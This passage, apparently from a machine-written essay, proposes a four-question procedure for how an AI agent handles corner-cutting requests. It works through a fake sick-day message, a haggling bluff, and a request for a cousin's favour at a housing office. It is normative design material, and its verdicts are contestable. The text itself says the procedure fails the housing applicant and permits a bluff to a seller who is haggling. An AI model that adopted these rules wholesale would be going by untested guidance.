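| Does the act deceive or harm a third party who hasn't accepted it? | If so, declines that part in every country | Hypernorms, and OpenAI's refund example |
| Which laws reach the act? | Declines if any of them forbids it | Company rules under which the stricter standard wins |
| What does the person addressed expect? | Adapts the wording, timing and form, and writes only what is literally true if it can't tell | Moral free space |
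| Is there a lawful way to the same end? | Offers it, including after declining | OpenAI's refund example, and companies' practice at ports |

*A combined procedure for requests that involve corner-cutting.*

The question about harm comes first because the law permits many lies. The question about expectations concerns the recipient of the message or gift, because the recipient's customs determine how they will understand it. Focusing on the recipient also makes it less useful for a user to invent a custom, since the claim that "everyone here does this" must still be true of that person.

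If a user writes, "I'm fine, but tell my manager I've got a cold so I can have Friday off," the agent declines because the message would deceive the employer. This holds under any country's sick-pay rules, because a manager who accepts an employee's word expects it to be true. The agent offers to ask for a day's holiday instead.

The answer is less obvious if the manager has said, "Just call it a sick day, nobody minds." She expects the message and isn't deceived, but the sick pay comes from the company, and she may have no authority to give it away. The agent should still leave the cold out of the message. It can ask her to approve a day of paid leave instead, which she can do openly if she has the authority.

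The haggling bluff is harder to judge because the first question depends on the third. "I can't go above 70" deceives a seller only if he takes it literally, so the agent has to look for signs of what he expects. If his advertisement says "or nearest offer" and he has already come down from 120 to 95, he is haggling and will probably treat 70 as an opening offer. If it says "fixed price", he may well believe the buyer. The law seldom decides whether such a bluff is acceptable.

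If the seller is plainly haggling, the procedure allows the bluff, though a developer that bans white lies would still forbid it. The choice matters little to the user, who can ask whether the seller would take 70. The invented shop fails the first question with either kind of seller, because even an experienced haggler has no reason to expect made-up evidence about the market.

The procedure does worst when an office grants favours to people with connections and ignores everyone else. Suppose a city's housing office lets 30 flats a year, and 35 new applicants with a relative on the staff join the list every year. All 30 flats go to them, and an applicant without a connection never gets one.

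Suppose she now discovers that her cousin works there, and asks her agent to get him to put her first. The agent can't tell who would lose the flat. If it would otherwise go to another household with a relative in the office, she takes little that the other household had a right to. If the office still gives a few flats to people in their proper order, she may take one from a family that has waited ten years. The law often doesn't cover unpaid favours, and where it does, as in Jordan, whether the favour is legal also depends on whose right it cancels. The cousin, as the person addressed, probably expects to be asked, but he isn't the one who would go without a home. Lawful routes exist but don't work in this office.

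Under the procedure, the agent would assume that someone else would lose out and decline to ask for priority. The woman then waits while her neighbours phone their own cousins. The agent can still ask the cousin about the woman's form and help her file a joint complaint with other families on the list, though in an office like this one that may not get any of them a flat.
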